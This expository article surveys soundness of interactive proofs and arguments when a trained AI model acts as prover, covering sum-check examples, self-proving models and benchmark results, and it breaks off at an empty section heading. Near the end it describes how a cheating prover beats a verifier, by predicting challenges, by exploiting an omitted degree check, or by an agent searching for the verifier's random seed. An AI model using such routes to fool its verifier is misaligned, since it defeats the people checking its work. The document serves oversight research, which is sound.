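# Information-theoretic and computational soundness when the prover is a trained model

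## What a soundness guarantee promises, and against whom

In cryptography and the theory of computation, a verifier is a person or program that has to decide whether a claim is true but cannot work out the answer alone. A prover is a more powerful party that tries to convince the verifier that the claim is true. The two exchange messages under fixed rules, called a protocol. The verifier uses randomness to choose its questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. Because it has no reason to trust the prover, the verifier relies on the protocol's soundness, a guarantee that it will almost never accept a false claim.

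An interactive proof is sound against every possible prover, however much computing power the prover has. An interactive argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power, and its soundness depends on some mathematical problem being too hard for them. For most of the subject's history, the prover was either a hypothetical party with unlimited computing power or a remote server. Researchers now want to use a trained AI model as the prover, and it is not obvious which of the two guarantees such a model prover needs.

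The question has become practical because models produce work that their overseers cannot afford to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a language model being trained to write long legal contracts. Marking a single contract as good or bad requires confirming that every passage is correct, and paying a person to read the whole document for one training label is far too expensive. The overseer would like to check a few passages and have the model supply the rest of the evidence, but that evidence would come from the same model whose work the overseer does not trust.

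*Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, distinguishes a model's average accuracy from trust in a particular answer. A user who knows that a model scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark still doesn't know whether a new answer is correct, just as a patient who knows that one in a hundred people dies in a certain operation doesn't know whether he will. Soundness applies to the particular answer because it bounds the chance of acceptance for each false claim separately. Goldwasser and Paradise propose putting a verifier between the model and the user. The verifier is ordinary hand-written code whose guarantees a person has proved on paper. This is more plausible than it sounds because, by the classical theorem IP = PSPACE, every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it takes,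 has an interactive proof with a fast verifier.

### Completeness and soundness

V denotes the verifier and P the honest prover, which follows the protocol on a true claim. P′ denotes a cheating prover, which may use any strategy to get a false claim accepted. An interactive proof must satisfy two conditions.

- **Completeness:** for every true claim x, V accepts with probability 1 after talking to P.
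- **Soundness with error δ:** for every false claim x and for every prover P′, V accepts with probability at most δ.

The probabilities are over V's coin tosses. The soundness error δ is the largest probability that V accepts a false claim in one run. It is a worst case over claims and provers, so a protocol that catches most cheating provers on most inputs can still have a soundness error of 1.

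A standard example shows how a weak verifier V can check a claim made by a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover claims that two networks of dots and lines, G₀ and G₁, differ, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. With n dots there are n! relabellings (n × (n−1) × … × 1), far too many for V to try. Instead, V secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which network it came from.

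If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same network with its nodes relabeled, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover has to guess how the coin fell and is right half the time. The soundness error is 1/2 for one round and 2^-k for k independent rounds, so forty rounds bring it below one in a trillion. More computing power does not help a cheating prover, because the message it receives contains no information about the coin. For this reason cryptographers call the guarantee of an interactive proof *information-theoretic* soundness, or *statistical* soundness.

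The definition goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985). The paper gives the prover "infinite power" and limits the verifier to polynomial time, meaning that the verifier's number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The soundness condition covers any machine in the prover's place, so the verifier doesn't need to trust that machine or know what it is. It needs to trust only the randomness of its own coins. The paper describes ordinary written proofs as proofs for a book, and interactive proofs as the kind a lecturer explains in class, where the audience can interrupt.

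László Babai independently developed much the same idea and presented it at the same 1985 conference. In his version, which Babai and Moran (1988) describe in detail, King Arthur recognises the "supernatural intellectual abilities" of the wizard Merlin but does not trust him. Arthur's coins are public, so Merlin sees every toss. The network protocol above would fail under this rule because it depends on a hidden coin. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser nevertheless proved in 1986 that the two systems can establish the same claims. Babai and Moran give a public-coin protocol for the network problem.

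### Soundness that rests on an assumption

The definition of an interactive argument changes a few words. Soundness must hold for every false claim and for every prover P′ *that runs in polynomial time*. Cryptographers call this *computational* soundness. As Chen and colleagues point out, a cheating prover's chance of success now depends on how long it runs. Side by side, for a false claim x, the two guarantees look like this:

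- Statistical: for every P′, Pr[V accepts x] ≤ δ.
- Computational: for every P′ that runs for at most t steps, Pr[V accepts x] ≤ ε(t, λ).

The security parameter λ sets the size of the underlying hard problem, such as the length of a digest or of a number that a cheating prover would have to factor. For a fixed t, ε shrinks as λ grows. If λ stays fixed, ε grows with t, and a cheating prover with enough time may succeed every time. A guarantee against polynomial-time provers lets t grow as any fixed power of λ and requires that the advantage gained by attacking the hard problem still shrink faster than one over any power of λ.

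Engineers need a figure for one particular λ, which they usually give in bits of security. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^k operations. A better attack may exist, since nobody has proved otherwise for the usual problems.

Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that an argument allows convincing "proofs" of false statements to exist, as long as finding one takes an enormous amount of computing power. An interactive proof rules them out, except for a small chance that the verifier's random choices lead it to accept one.

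Arguments originate in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988). In its protocol, the prover claims to know inputs that make a certain logical circuit output 1, and wants to convince the verifier without revealing them. In each round, the prover scrambles the circuit's truth tables and commits to every bit of the result. (A commitment is a short message that fixes data but hides it until the prover reveals it.) The verifier then randomly asks the prover either to open everything, to show that it scrambled the tables honestly, or to open one row in each table, to show a consistent computation that ends in 1. A prover that does not know suitable inputs can prepare for one request but not both, so the verifier catches it in each round with probability at least 1/2, and it survives k rounds with probability at most 2^-k.

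This resembles the network example except for the tape. A prover that could open one commitment as either 0 or 1 would meet both demands in every round, and extra rounds would not help the verifier. Brassard and colleagues could rule this out only by assuming that the prover cannot factor a large integer, or solve a related problem called the discrete logarithm, while the protocol is running. The prover cannot cheat after the protocol ends, so an attack that needs months of computing does no harm to a session that lasts a minute, provided the attacker could not start early.

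The name followed soon after. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, call a protocol an argument if the verifier's faith in the claim "must ultimately rest on an assumption". They drew the category wider than most people do now. The assumption could be a law of quantum physics, or that two provers have no way to talk to each other during the protocol. (They also objected strongly to colleagues who said "pseudo-proof".)

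Their paper points out that limiting the prover to polynomial time is not enough by itself. A polynomial-time prover with a fast factoring algorithm could cheat in one of their protocols, and nobody has shown that no such algorithm exists. Computational soundness therefore requires both that the prover is limited and that the particular problem is hard for any prover with that limit.

Researchers first accepted soundness against only computationally limited provers for the sake of secrecy. Theorists had strong evidence that no interactive proof could establish certain important claims while revealing nothing beyond their truth, yet Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau had a protocol that did so. The results seemed contradictory because they used "protocol" in different senses: the first allowed the prover unlimited computing power, and the second did not. Kilian's 1992 protocol added a benefit that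 matters more for AI, because it let the verifier check a proof with little computation.

### One stored file, checked two ways

*State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verified computation, raises the question of how anyone can be sure of data that a third party stores. The problem is simple enough to work through under both information-theoretic and computational soundness.

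Suppose the verifier has a file of n = 1,000,000 numbers, a₁ to aₙ, each between 0 and p − 1, where p is the prime 2^61 − 1. All arithmetic is modulo p, so the numbers are elements of a finite field. The file takes up about 7.6 megabytes. The verifier gives it to the prover, deletes its own copy and later asks for it back. The prover claims to return the same file, and how well the verifier can check that claim depends on what small note the verifier kept.

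**A secret point.** Before handing over the file, the verifier treats it as a polynomial,

f(X) = a₁ + a₂X + a₃X² + … + aₙXⁿ⁻¹.

The verifier picks a point r at random from the p possible values, computes f(r) and keeps r and f(r), about 122 bits in all. When a file comes back, the verifier forms the polynomial g from it in the same way and accepts only if g(r) = f(r), which always holds for the right file.

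Now suppose that the prover returns a wrong file. Then f − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1. It has at most n − 1 roots, so f and g agree at no more than 999,999 of the p points. The wrong file passes only if r is one of them. The study notes *Reed-Solomon Encoding and Fingerprinting* give an upper bound of (n − 1)/p on this probability, which here is about 4 × 10^-13.

This bound doesn't depend on the prover's speed. Even if the prover spent a billion years choosing a g that differs from f, the two would agree at no more than 999,999 points, and the verifier picks r at random from more than two quintillion. The verifier must keep r secret, though, because a prover that learned it could return f(X) + (X − r), which differs from the true file in two numbers and passes with certainty. Apart from keeping r secret, the verifier has to trust only its own coin flips, which is the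 one form of trust that Goldwasser and colleagues ask of it.

The verifier could instead keep a 256-bit digest of the file, computed with a collision-resistant hash function. Such a function maps long strings to short digests, and nobody can feasibly find two strings with the same digest. When a file comes back, the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the stored digest.

There are roughly 2^61,000,000 possible files but only 2^256 digests, so an average of about 2^60,999,744 files share each digest. A huge number of wrong files would therefore pass the check, and a prover with unlimited computing power could search until it found one. As an interactive proof, the check has a soundness error of 1, so it gives no guarantee. It is safe only as long as nobody finds a wrong file that passes.

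How hard is that? It depends on who chose the file.

If the verifier chose the digest, the prover needs a second file that hashes to it. If the prover can't exploit the hash function's internal structure, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^-256, so the search takes about 2^256 attempts.

If the prover chose the file, it can prepare to cheat beforehand by finding a collision, which is any two files with the same digest. Among t files there are about t²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so a match becomes likely once t is near 2^128. The prover then hands over one file of the pair and later returns whichever suits it. A 256-bit digest therefore gives only 128 bits of security when the prover chose the file, compared with 256 when it did not.

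| Work done by the cheat | Chance of matching a given digest | Chance of a collision between its own files |
|---|---|---|
| 2^80 hashes | 2^-176 | about 2^-97 |
| 2^128 hashes | 2^-128 | roughly even |
| 2^256 hashes | better than even | practically certain |

A collision search of this kind is still infeasible in practice. A machine that computed 10^18 digests a second would need around ten trillion years to compute 2^128 of them. For interactive arguments, though, 128 is usually the figure to use, because the prover commits to data it creates itself. In the arguments that Chen and colleagues build for checking AI models, the prover writes and hashes a record of the questions it claims to have put to a human or a database, along with the answers. The bound for the secret-point check is the same whoever wrote the file, so long as the verifier reads the file once and then picks r at random.

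The soundness error of 4 × 10^-13, about 2^-41, and the 128-bit figure measure different things. The first is a cheating prover's chance of passing, which no amount of work within a single run can improve. The second measures how much computation cheating takes, and a prover that can do that much, or that finds a flaw in the hash function that reduces it, can pass at will. Keeping a second independent secret point would square the soundness error, to about 2 × 10^-25, and take another 122 bits of storage. The 41-bit and 128-bit figures are both for one run, and repeated attempts affect them in different ways.

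Read literally, the digest's guarantee "for every polynomial-time prover" fails for any fixed hash function. A collision exists for every such function, so a short, fast program that prints it also exists, even if nobody could write that program down. Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining a large family of functions and having the protocol pick one at random, so that a collision memorised for one function is of no use against most of the others. Practical systems often skip the random choice and use one published function. They rely on no one knowing a collision for it, which is a fact about human (and now machine) knowledge rather than about which programs exist.

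### Limits on the honest prover and on the cheating one

The 1985 definition put no limit on the computing power of any prover, honest or cheating. That is fine for a theory of what is provable in principle, but useless for a trained model, which has to carry out the honest prover's computation. In the proof of IP = PSPACE, that computation may be astronomically long. Gozon and Tian add that a completeness guarantee doesn't show how to train a model to act as the honest prover, a problem that researchers working on self-proving models try to solve.

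A protocol is *doubly efficient* if its honest prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier does far less work than the computation it checks. Chen and colleagues want the verifier to run in close to linear time, which is little more than it needs to read the claim. The computation may also consult an oracle, a source of answers (such as a human judge) whose inner workings the protocol cannot use. In that case, they want the verifier to ask the oracle only a small share of the questions itself.

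The name invites a misunderstanding. Both efficiencies belong to parties that follow the rules, and neither one limits the cheat.

| Kind of protocol | Honest prover | Cheating prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof, as defined in 1985 | no limit | no limit | polynomial time |
| Doubly efficient interactive proof | polynomial time | no limit | near-linear time |
| Doubly efficient interactive argument | polynomial time | polynomial time, and a problem it cannot solve | near-linear time |

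A construction by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, which Chen and colleagues use as a building block, shows that the middle row is achievable. It applies to a computation written as a circuit of S logical gates, where the longest chain from input to output has D gates. The honest prover's work is polynomial in S. The verifier's work is proportional to the length of the input plus D, up to factors that grow only with the logarithm of S. For a circuit with a billion gates but few in sequence, this is a tiny fraction of the work of redoing the computation. The verifier can choose any σ to get a soundness error of 2^-σ, and the verifier's work grows in proportion to σ. This bound holds even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

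AI models are finite computers, so a protocol that uses one as the prover must have an efficient honest prover. This limit does not by itself justify giving up soundness against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues present four doubly efficient protocols for model provers, two with statistical soundness and two with computational soundness.

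## The case for soundness against every possible prover

Some researchers want to keep the 1985 guarantee for trained models and assume nothing about what the prover can compute. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) builds this guarantee into the definition of a *self-proving model*, which gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. Goldwasser and her coauthor Guy Rothblum also helped devise the doubly efficient proof system for circuits described above.

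### Self-proving models

The definition starts with a function F* that gives the correct output for every input x, and a distribution μ of inputs. The model reads x and outputs y. The verifier V then sends a query, the model answers, and this continues for a fixed number of rounds until V accepts or rejects. A person writes V for this one function and proves that it has some soundness error s:

for every input x, every wrong output y ≠ F*(x) and every prover P, Pr[V accepts] ≤ s.

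Amit and colleagues write P_θ for a model with weights θ, but they use a plain P in the soundness condition. They explain in a footnote that they did this on purpose, because the condition covers all possible provers, not just those that some setting of the weights could produce. It therefore covers future models, a model with access to a supercomputer, and a human fraudster who has read V's source code.

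The model has to meet a much weaker condition. It is *β-self-proving* if V accepts with probability at least β when x is drawn from μ and the model supplies both the output and the answers to V's queries. The condition averages over inputs because nobody can expect training to produce a perfect copy of the honest prover. Classical completeness doesn't cover a model that is nearly right, since a prover that departs slightly from the honest strategy may fail to convince V at all.

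The two conditions together say something about correctness. Let c be the probability that the model's output is correct. V can accept in two ways:

Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and y is correct] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong].

The first term is at most c. The second is at most s, because soundness means V accepts any particular wrong output with probability at most s. So β ≤ c + s, which gives c ≥ β − s. If V accepts a model's outputs 96% of the time and has a soundness error of one in a million, the model is correct on at least 95.9999% of inputs.

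This bound is useful because applying it doesn't require the correct answers F*(x). An overseer can estimate β by running V on a sample of inputs and counting acceptances.

A user who has one accepted answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong accepted answers make up at most s of all runs, and accepted answers make up β, so at most s/β of accepted answers are wrong. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.01, that is about 1.1%. With β = 0.02 and the same s, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong. A verifier for a weak model therefore needs a soundness error well below the model's acceptance rate, which the protocols below can achieve with little overhead.

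Amit and colleagues tested whether training can produce such a model. They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove each answer with a pair of integers called Bézout coefficients. For 84 and 30, the model would answer 6 and supply −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor that can be written this way must be the greatest one, so no false claim can pass and the soundness error is zero.

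The ordinary model found the right GCD for 99.8% of test pairs but proved none of its answers. The researchers then trained a model on transcripts of exchanges that V had accepted. It was right 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded the model whenever V accepted raised the share of answers it proved to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm in the training transcripts produced the highest share, 96.0%.

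In the 60.3% result, V accepted no wrong answers, but on more than a third of inputs it rejected a right answer because the model gave no valid proof. The experiment is also a very easy case, since a computer can find the GCD of two small numbers faster than it can run a transformer. Each new task would need its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model.

### Why unlimited computing power does not help

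The GCD verifier sends the prover no questions and uses no randomness, because a short certificate is enough to check the claim. Many claims have no known short certificate, such as a claim about how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. For a formula with n yes-or-no variables, that count is a sum of 2^n terms. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the *sum-check protocol* in 1990 to check such a sum in n short rounds, and most of the proof systems in this section depend on it.

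A case with two variables is small enough to do by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so there are 101 possible values. Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + 3.

The values of g at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 3, 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 17. The prover claims this total, and the verifier must check it while evaluating g only once.

The prover first sums over x₂ alone, leaving x₁ as an unknown X, and sends the result, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 6. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 6 and 11, add up to 17. It then picks a random challenge, say 10, and substitutes it for X to get 56. The original claim about four terms is now the claim that two terms, g(10,0) and g(10,1), add up to 56.

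In the second round the prover sends g(10, X) = 10X + 23. The verifier checks that 23 + 33 = 56 and picks another random challenge, say 7, at which the polynomial equals 93. No variables remain, so the verifier computes g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 + 3 = 93 itself and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims 18. It can't send 5X + 6, because 6 + 11 is not 18, so it has to send another polynomial of degree at most 1. The table shows what happens when the prover sends 6X + 6 and receives the same two challenges.

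| Step | Honest prover | Prover that claims 18 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 6 | 6X + 6 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 11 = 17 | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Value at challenge 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Second message | 10X + 23 | 20X + 23 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 23 + 33 = 56 | 23 + 43 = 66 |
| Value at challenge 7 | 93 | 163, which is 62 modulo 101 |
| Verifier's own value of g(10,7) | 93, so it accepts | 93, so it rejects |

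The cheating prover passed every check except the last. Because its claimed total was false, it had to send a false polynomial, which the first challenge turned into a false claim about a smaller sum. This repeated until the verifier could check the remaining claim directly.

The prover can succeed only if a challenge lands on a point where its false polynomial equals the true one. In the first round the difference between the two is (6X + 6) − (5X + 6) = X, which is zero only when the challenge is 0. Whatever false polynomial the prover sends, the difference has degree at most 1, and its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 1, so it is nonzero and has at most one root. The prover therefore succeeds in the first round with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise, it must defend another false claim in the second round, where it again succeeds with probability at most 1/101. Adding the two gives a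 soundness error of at most 2/101, or just under 2%.

A prover with unlimited computing power could do better by choosing its lucky number. To escape on a challenge of 10, for example, it would send 90X + 65, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18 and whose value at 10 is 56, the same as for the honest polynomial. It can arrange this for any number except 51. But it has to commit to one lucky number before the verifier draws the challenge, and no amount of computation lets it predict the draw. The best possible cheat succeeds with probability 1/101 + (100/101)(1/101) = 201/10,201, just below the simple bound of 202/10,201. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) uses the same kind of round-by-round calculation to refine the bound in general.

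For n variables, each with degree at most d, the bound is nd divided by the number of field elements. Some statements of the theorem give a looser bound. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses the polynomial's total degree instead of d, which would give 4/101 here because x₁x₂ has total degree 2. It also notes that using the largest degree in any single variable gives a tighter bound.

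An error of 2% is too high for most purposes, but a larger field reduces it with little extra work. With the prime 2^61 − 1 from the stored-file example, the error falls from 2/101 to about 9 × 10^-19. The protocol still has two rounds, and the prover still sends two coefficients in each. Every extra bit in the size of the numbers halves the error.

### Which computations have such proofs

Sum-check can be used to verify much more than sums. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir used it to prove IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, and the theorem means that every problem in the class has an interactive proof with a fast verifier.

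The proof concerns statements such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z...", where each variable is true or false and a logical formula follows. Whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length is a question of this kind, and every PSPACE problem can be translated into one. Shamir's method turns the statement into arithmetic. "And" becomes multiplication, and "not" becomes subtraction from 1. "For every x" multiplies together the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are those two values. The whole statement then evaluates to 1 if true and 0 if false, and a variant of sum-check removes the operations one at a time. Multiplication keeps raising the degree of the polynomials, so the protocol uses extra rounds to bring it back down.

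This is the widest range of claims that a proof with a fast verifier can cover, and Amit and colleagues cite it when they describe how general their definition is. But the honest prover may have to work through every combination of the remaining variables to write each message. With 100 variables, that is about 10^30 combinations, and no shortcut works for every formula.

Better engineering is unlikely to give a model an efficient honest strategy for every problem in PSPACE. If a problem had an interactive proof whose honest prover ran in polynomial time, anyone could run the prover and the verifier together on one computer and see whether the verifier accepts. That would solve the problem in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. So an efficient honest prover can exist only for problems that are already feasible to solve, and most theorists believe that PSPACE contains much harder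 problems than these.

A more modest goal is an honest prover whose work stays in proportion to that of the computation itself. Theorists are still pursuing this goal, as the title of *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) indicates.

The protocol of Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum (GKR) achieves this for a large class of computations. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describes it as a "scaled down" version of Shamir's protocol in which the prover is efficient. For an input of length n, a circuit with S gates and depth D, and a soundness error of 2^-σ, the verifier runs in time O(σ · (n + D · polylog(S))), where polylog(S) is a fixed power of the logarithm of S. The time depends on D because the protocol works back through the circuit one layer at a time, starting from the output.

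Each gate takes its inputs from the layer below, so the value of a layer at any point can be written as a sum over pairs of positions in the layer below. The prover and verifier run sum-check on that sum. At the end, the verifier needs the values of the layer below at two random points. The prover supplies these values, along with a polynomial for the layer's values along the line through the two points. The verifier then picks a random point on the line, which leaves a single claim about the layer below. After D such steps, the claim is about the input, which the verifier can read.

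A wide layer adds little to the verifier's work because the number of sum-check rounds grows with the logarithm of the width, but each extra layer adds another sum-check. The sum-checks must run in order because each starts from a random point produced by the previous one. If every gate depends on the one before, the verifier saves no work compared with doing the computation itself.

The circuit's wiring also has to be regular. Amit and colleagues state the result for "log-space uniform" circuits, which means that a program with very little memory can work out how the gates connect. Without such a pattern, the verifier would have to read the whole circuit description, which could take as long as running the circuit. For computations that need little memory, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found another method in 2016 that uses polynomial time and a constant number of rounds.

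Efficient honest provers also matter for training, because they can produce the accepted transcripts from which a model learns. If no efficient prover exists, a trainer can sometimes start from a solution and construct an input to match. Amit and colleagues give the example of a prime p paired with the prime factors of p − 1. Finding those factors from p is generally hard, but it is easy to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on such pairs may learn patterns specific to how they were generated and do badly on inputs from elsewhere.

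### Language-model agents as provers

The GCD model was tiny and its proof took one message. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, 2026) asked whether general-purpose models can act as the prover in the protocols above. Their benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, gives a language-model agent a true claim, a description of the protocol and a program for sending messages to a verifier called Arthur. The agent can write and run code, and it has ten minutes and one attempt.

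The benchmark contains 100 cases. In 36, the agent has to find and submit a single certificate. Another 24 use existing tools for checking mathematics and software, and the remaining 40 are multi-round proofs from six families.

| What the agent must prove | Upper bound on soundness error |
|---|---|
| Two networks differ | 2^-24 |
| A sum over all 0/1 assignments has a given value | below 2^-50 |
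| An arithmetic circuit has a given output (GKR) | below 2^-49 |
| A logical circuit has many distinct outputs | e^-16, just below 2^-23 |
| A quantified formula is true (Shamir's method) | below 2^-49 |
| A network has a route that visits every dot once and returns to its start | 2^-24 |

All six bounds are below 2^-23, or about one in eight million. In the last protocol, the prover commits to data before the challenge arrives, so its bound holds against a prover with unlimited computing power only if the commitment binds such a prover too.

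These are far larger than the example with 101 elements. The sum-check cases have at least 2^288 terms. One GKR case sorts eight records with a circuit of 37 layers and about 527,000 positions, and Arthur sends 499 random challenges.

Shu and colleagues tested ten models in eleven configurations, running one model with two sets of agent software. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 24 of the 40 multi-round proofs, Claude-5-Opus completed 18, and Kimi-K3 completed 3. The other eight configurations completed between 7 and 13. Totals over all 100 cases ranged from 22 to 62. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 21 of the 40 in three repeated runs, so its 24 was somewhat lucky.

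Many of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Of GPT-5.6-Sol's 16 failed proofs, 7 involved execution errors, such as malformed messages or losing track of the exchange. The weaker GPT-5.6-Terra went from 9 proofs to 14 when the researchers gave it only practical advice, such as to record Arthur's messages and leave time for the final submission. It reached 22 when they told it how each instance was built and outlined a strategy.

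That last result reflects how the researchers chose the cases. Each case has hidden structure that makes the honest proof feasible. In one sum-check case with 384 variables, every term splits into factors that each depend on one variable, so the whole sum is a product of 384 small sums. An agent that notices this can calculate the sum easily instead of adding up 2^384 terms. The researchers also kept only cases that GPT-5.6-Sol could finish in time when given the reference solution. The scores therefore show that current agents can carry out the honest prover's part when a tractable method exists, but they aren't success rates for problems in general.

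The benchmark results also don't measure resistance to cheating, because every claim in the scored benchmark is true and no agent tried to get a false one accepted. A pass therefore tests completeness. The soundness bounds come entirely from mathematical proofs. People who hold this position consider that appropriate, because no experiment with ten models could establish a claim about every possible prover.

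Shu and colleagues propose an extension in which an agent would receive an open question and two separate sessions, one for proving "yes" and one for proving "no". The agent would score only if Arthur accepted in exactly one of them. The examiner would not need to know the answer, because soundness would make Arthur very unlikely to accept the false side. They suggest trying this on the Conway 99-graph problem, which asks whether a certain highly symmetric network exists.

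### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

The best argument for requiring soundness against every possible prover is that nobody has to estimate how capable the prover is. A guarantee against limited provers is only as good as the estimate of their limits, and that estimate would have to cover models that nobody has built yet. The soundness bound of the sum-check protocol depends only on the number of variables, the degree of the polynomial and the size of the field. If a verifier has a soundness error of 2^-50 against every prover, that bound holds in each run against today's models and any later one, including a model that has discovered a fast way to factor large numbers or find hash collisions. The verifier's designers can also publish its code and let models train on it without weakening the guarantee.

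I find no serious dispute about this part of the argument.

 The disagreements concern its price and its reach, because the theorem holds only under certain conditions.

The claim must have a precise meaning. Amit and colleagues define a wrong answer relative to a function F*. One version of their definition allows several correct outputs, and another accepts answers within a stated margin of error, such as a count of primes that is off by no more than a fixed amount. "This contract protects the client" has no such definition, and tasks that depend on human judgement need protocols that can consult an oracle. Even for precise claims, the messages can be long. Theorists have strong evidence that interactive proofs for many problems with short certificates can't be much shorter than the certificates.

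The verifier also has to be correct, because a small mistake can greatly weaken soundness. In the example above, suppose a programmer leaves out the check that each message has degree at most 1. A prover that claims 18 can then send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals 5X + 6 everywhere except at X = 0, where its value is 7. The values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 11, which add up to 18. For any challenge other than 0, the next claim is true, and the prover can follow the protocol honestly from there. Leaving out the check therefore raises the soundness error from 2% to more than 99%.

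Machine-checked proofs reduce this risk. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* provides one for sum-check, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on it for an application of GKR. A proof about the protocol does not show that the running program implements it correctly. In MERLIN-BENCH, an AI agent wrote the verifiers. Automated tests confirmed that they rejected some invalid proofs, and the human reviewers focused on whether that testing was sound rather than on the details of the code. That is reasonable for a benchmark of true claims, but it would be a weak basis for trusting a model with an incentive to cheat.

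Finally, soundness requires that the prover cannot predict the challenges, as Amit and colleagues note. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 10 could send 90X + 65 and get its false total of 18 accepted every time. A designer who uses the Fiat–Shamir transform to replace the verifier's coins with a hash function loses the guarantee against unlimited provers. The theorem also assumes that the prover sees only the messages the verifier sends. An agent that can run code might look for the random seed on the verifier's machine, and the bound on polynomial roots gives no protection against that. Shu and colleagues keep the evaluator's private files outside the agent's workspace, forbid the agent to search for them, and record unauthorised access as an error.

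## The case for soundness against computationally bounded provers

A guarantee against provers with unlimited computing power is worth having only if such a prover might exist. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, argues that none will. He and two coauthors wrote the 1985 definition, which put no limit on the prover, but he observes that "no prover in our universe" can carry out 2^1,000 steps of computation while the human race exists. On this view, requiring soundness against every prover rules out useful protocols without adding any protection.

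As Brassard and Crépeau pointed out, even a limited prover can cheat if the underlying problem turns out to be easy. Micali's paper lists two popular candidates for collision-resistant functions, MD4 and the US government's standard hash function of the time, and researchers have published collisions for both. A very capable model might be better than people at finding collisions. A verifier that accepts this risk can check an enormous certificate while reading almost none of it.

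### Kilian's protocol

*A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (Kilian, 1992) introduced the first protocol that made this possible. Micali independently found essentially the same construction but hadn't written it up. The protocol works for every NP statement, meaning every claim that has a certificate anyone can check in polynomial time, such as "this formula has a satisfying assignment" or "this theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines".

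The prover can send the whole certificate, which gives a soundness error of zero, but the verifier then has to read all of it. Checking a few random lines doesn't work, because one wrong line is enough to "prove" a false theorem. A verifier that reads a hundred lines out of a million will miss that line 99.99% of the time.

In the early 1990s theorists found a way to rewrite a certificate as a longer string, called a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), that can be checked with a random test that reads only a few symbols. If the claim is true, the rewritten string always passes, and if the claim is false, every string fails with probability at least 1/2. Like the secret-point check of a stored file, the rewriting relies on the fact that two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so an error in one place changes the values almost everywhere. Repeating the test k times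 reduces the chance that a false claim passes to at most 2^-k.

A PCP alone doesn't let the verifier read less. If the prover sends the whole string, the verifier has to receive every symbol, and the string is longer than the original certificate. If the prover keeps the string and answers questions about it, a cheating prover can make up each answer after hearing the question and succeed every time. The prover has to fix the string in advance without sending it, which it can do with a *hash tree*, invented by Ralph Merkle.

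Take a PCP of 2^30 symbols, about a billion, and a hash function with 256-bit digests. The protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover writes the PCP and hashes each symbol to get 2^30 digests. It hashes these in pairs to get 2^29 digests, hashes those in pairs, and continues for 30 levels until one digest is left, called the root. It sends the root to the verifier.
2. The verifier chooses random positions according to the PCP test and sends them to the prover.
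3. For each position, the prover sends the symbol and its *authentication path*. The path contains one digest from each level, namely the one that the prover paired with the digest on the way up from that symbol.
4. The verifier hashes the symbol, combines the result with the first digest in the path, hashes again, and works its way up. It accepts if every path ends at the root it received in step 1 and the symbols pass the PCP test.

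In a tree with eight leaves numbered 000 to 111, the path for leaf 011 contains the digests at 010, 00 and 1. The verifier computes the digest at 01 from the symbol at 011 and the digest at 010. It then computes the digest at 0 from the digests at 00 and 01, and the root from the digests at 0 and 1.

If the PCP has 2^30 symbols, a path has 30 digests of 32 bytes each, so one opening takes 960 bytes plus the symbol itself. For a test that reads 100 positions, the openings take less than 100 kilobytes and the verifier computes 3,100 hashes, while the full PCP would fill a gigabyte at one byte per symbol. Doubling the PCP's length adds only 32 bytes to each opening. The prover, however, has to write the PCP and compute about 2^31 hashes.

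A trained model acting as the prover only has to find the certificate, because ordinary software can write the PCP, build the tree and answer the verifier's queries.

### Opening one position two ways

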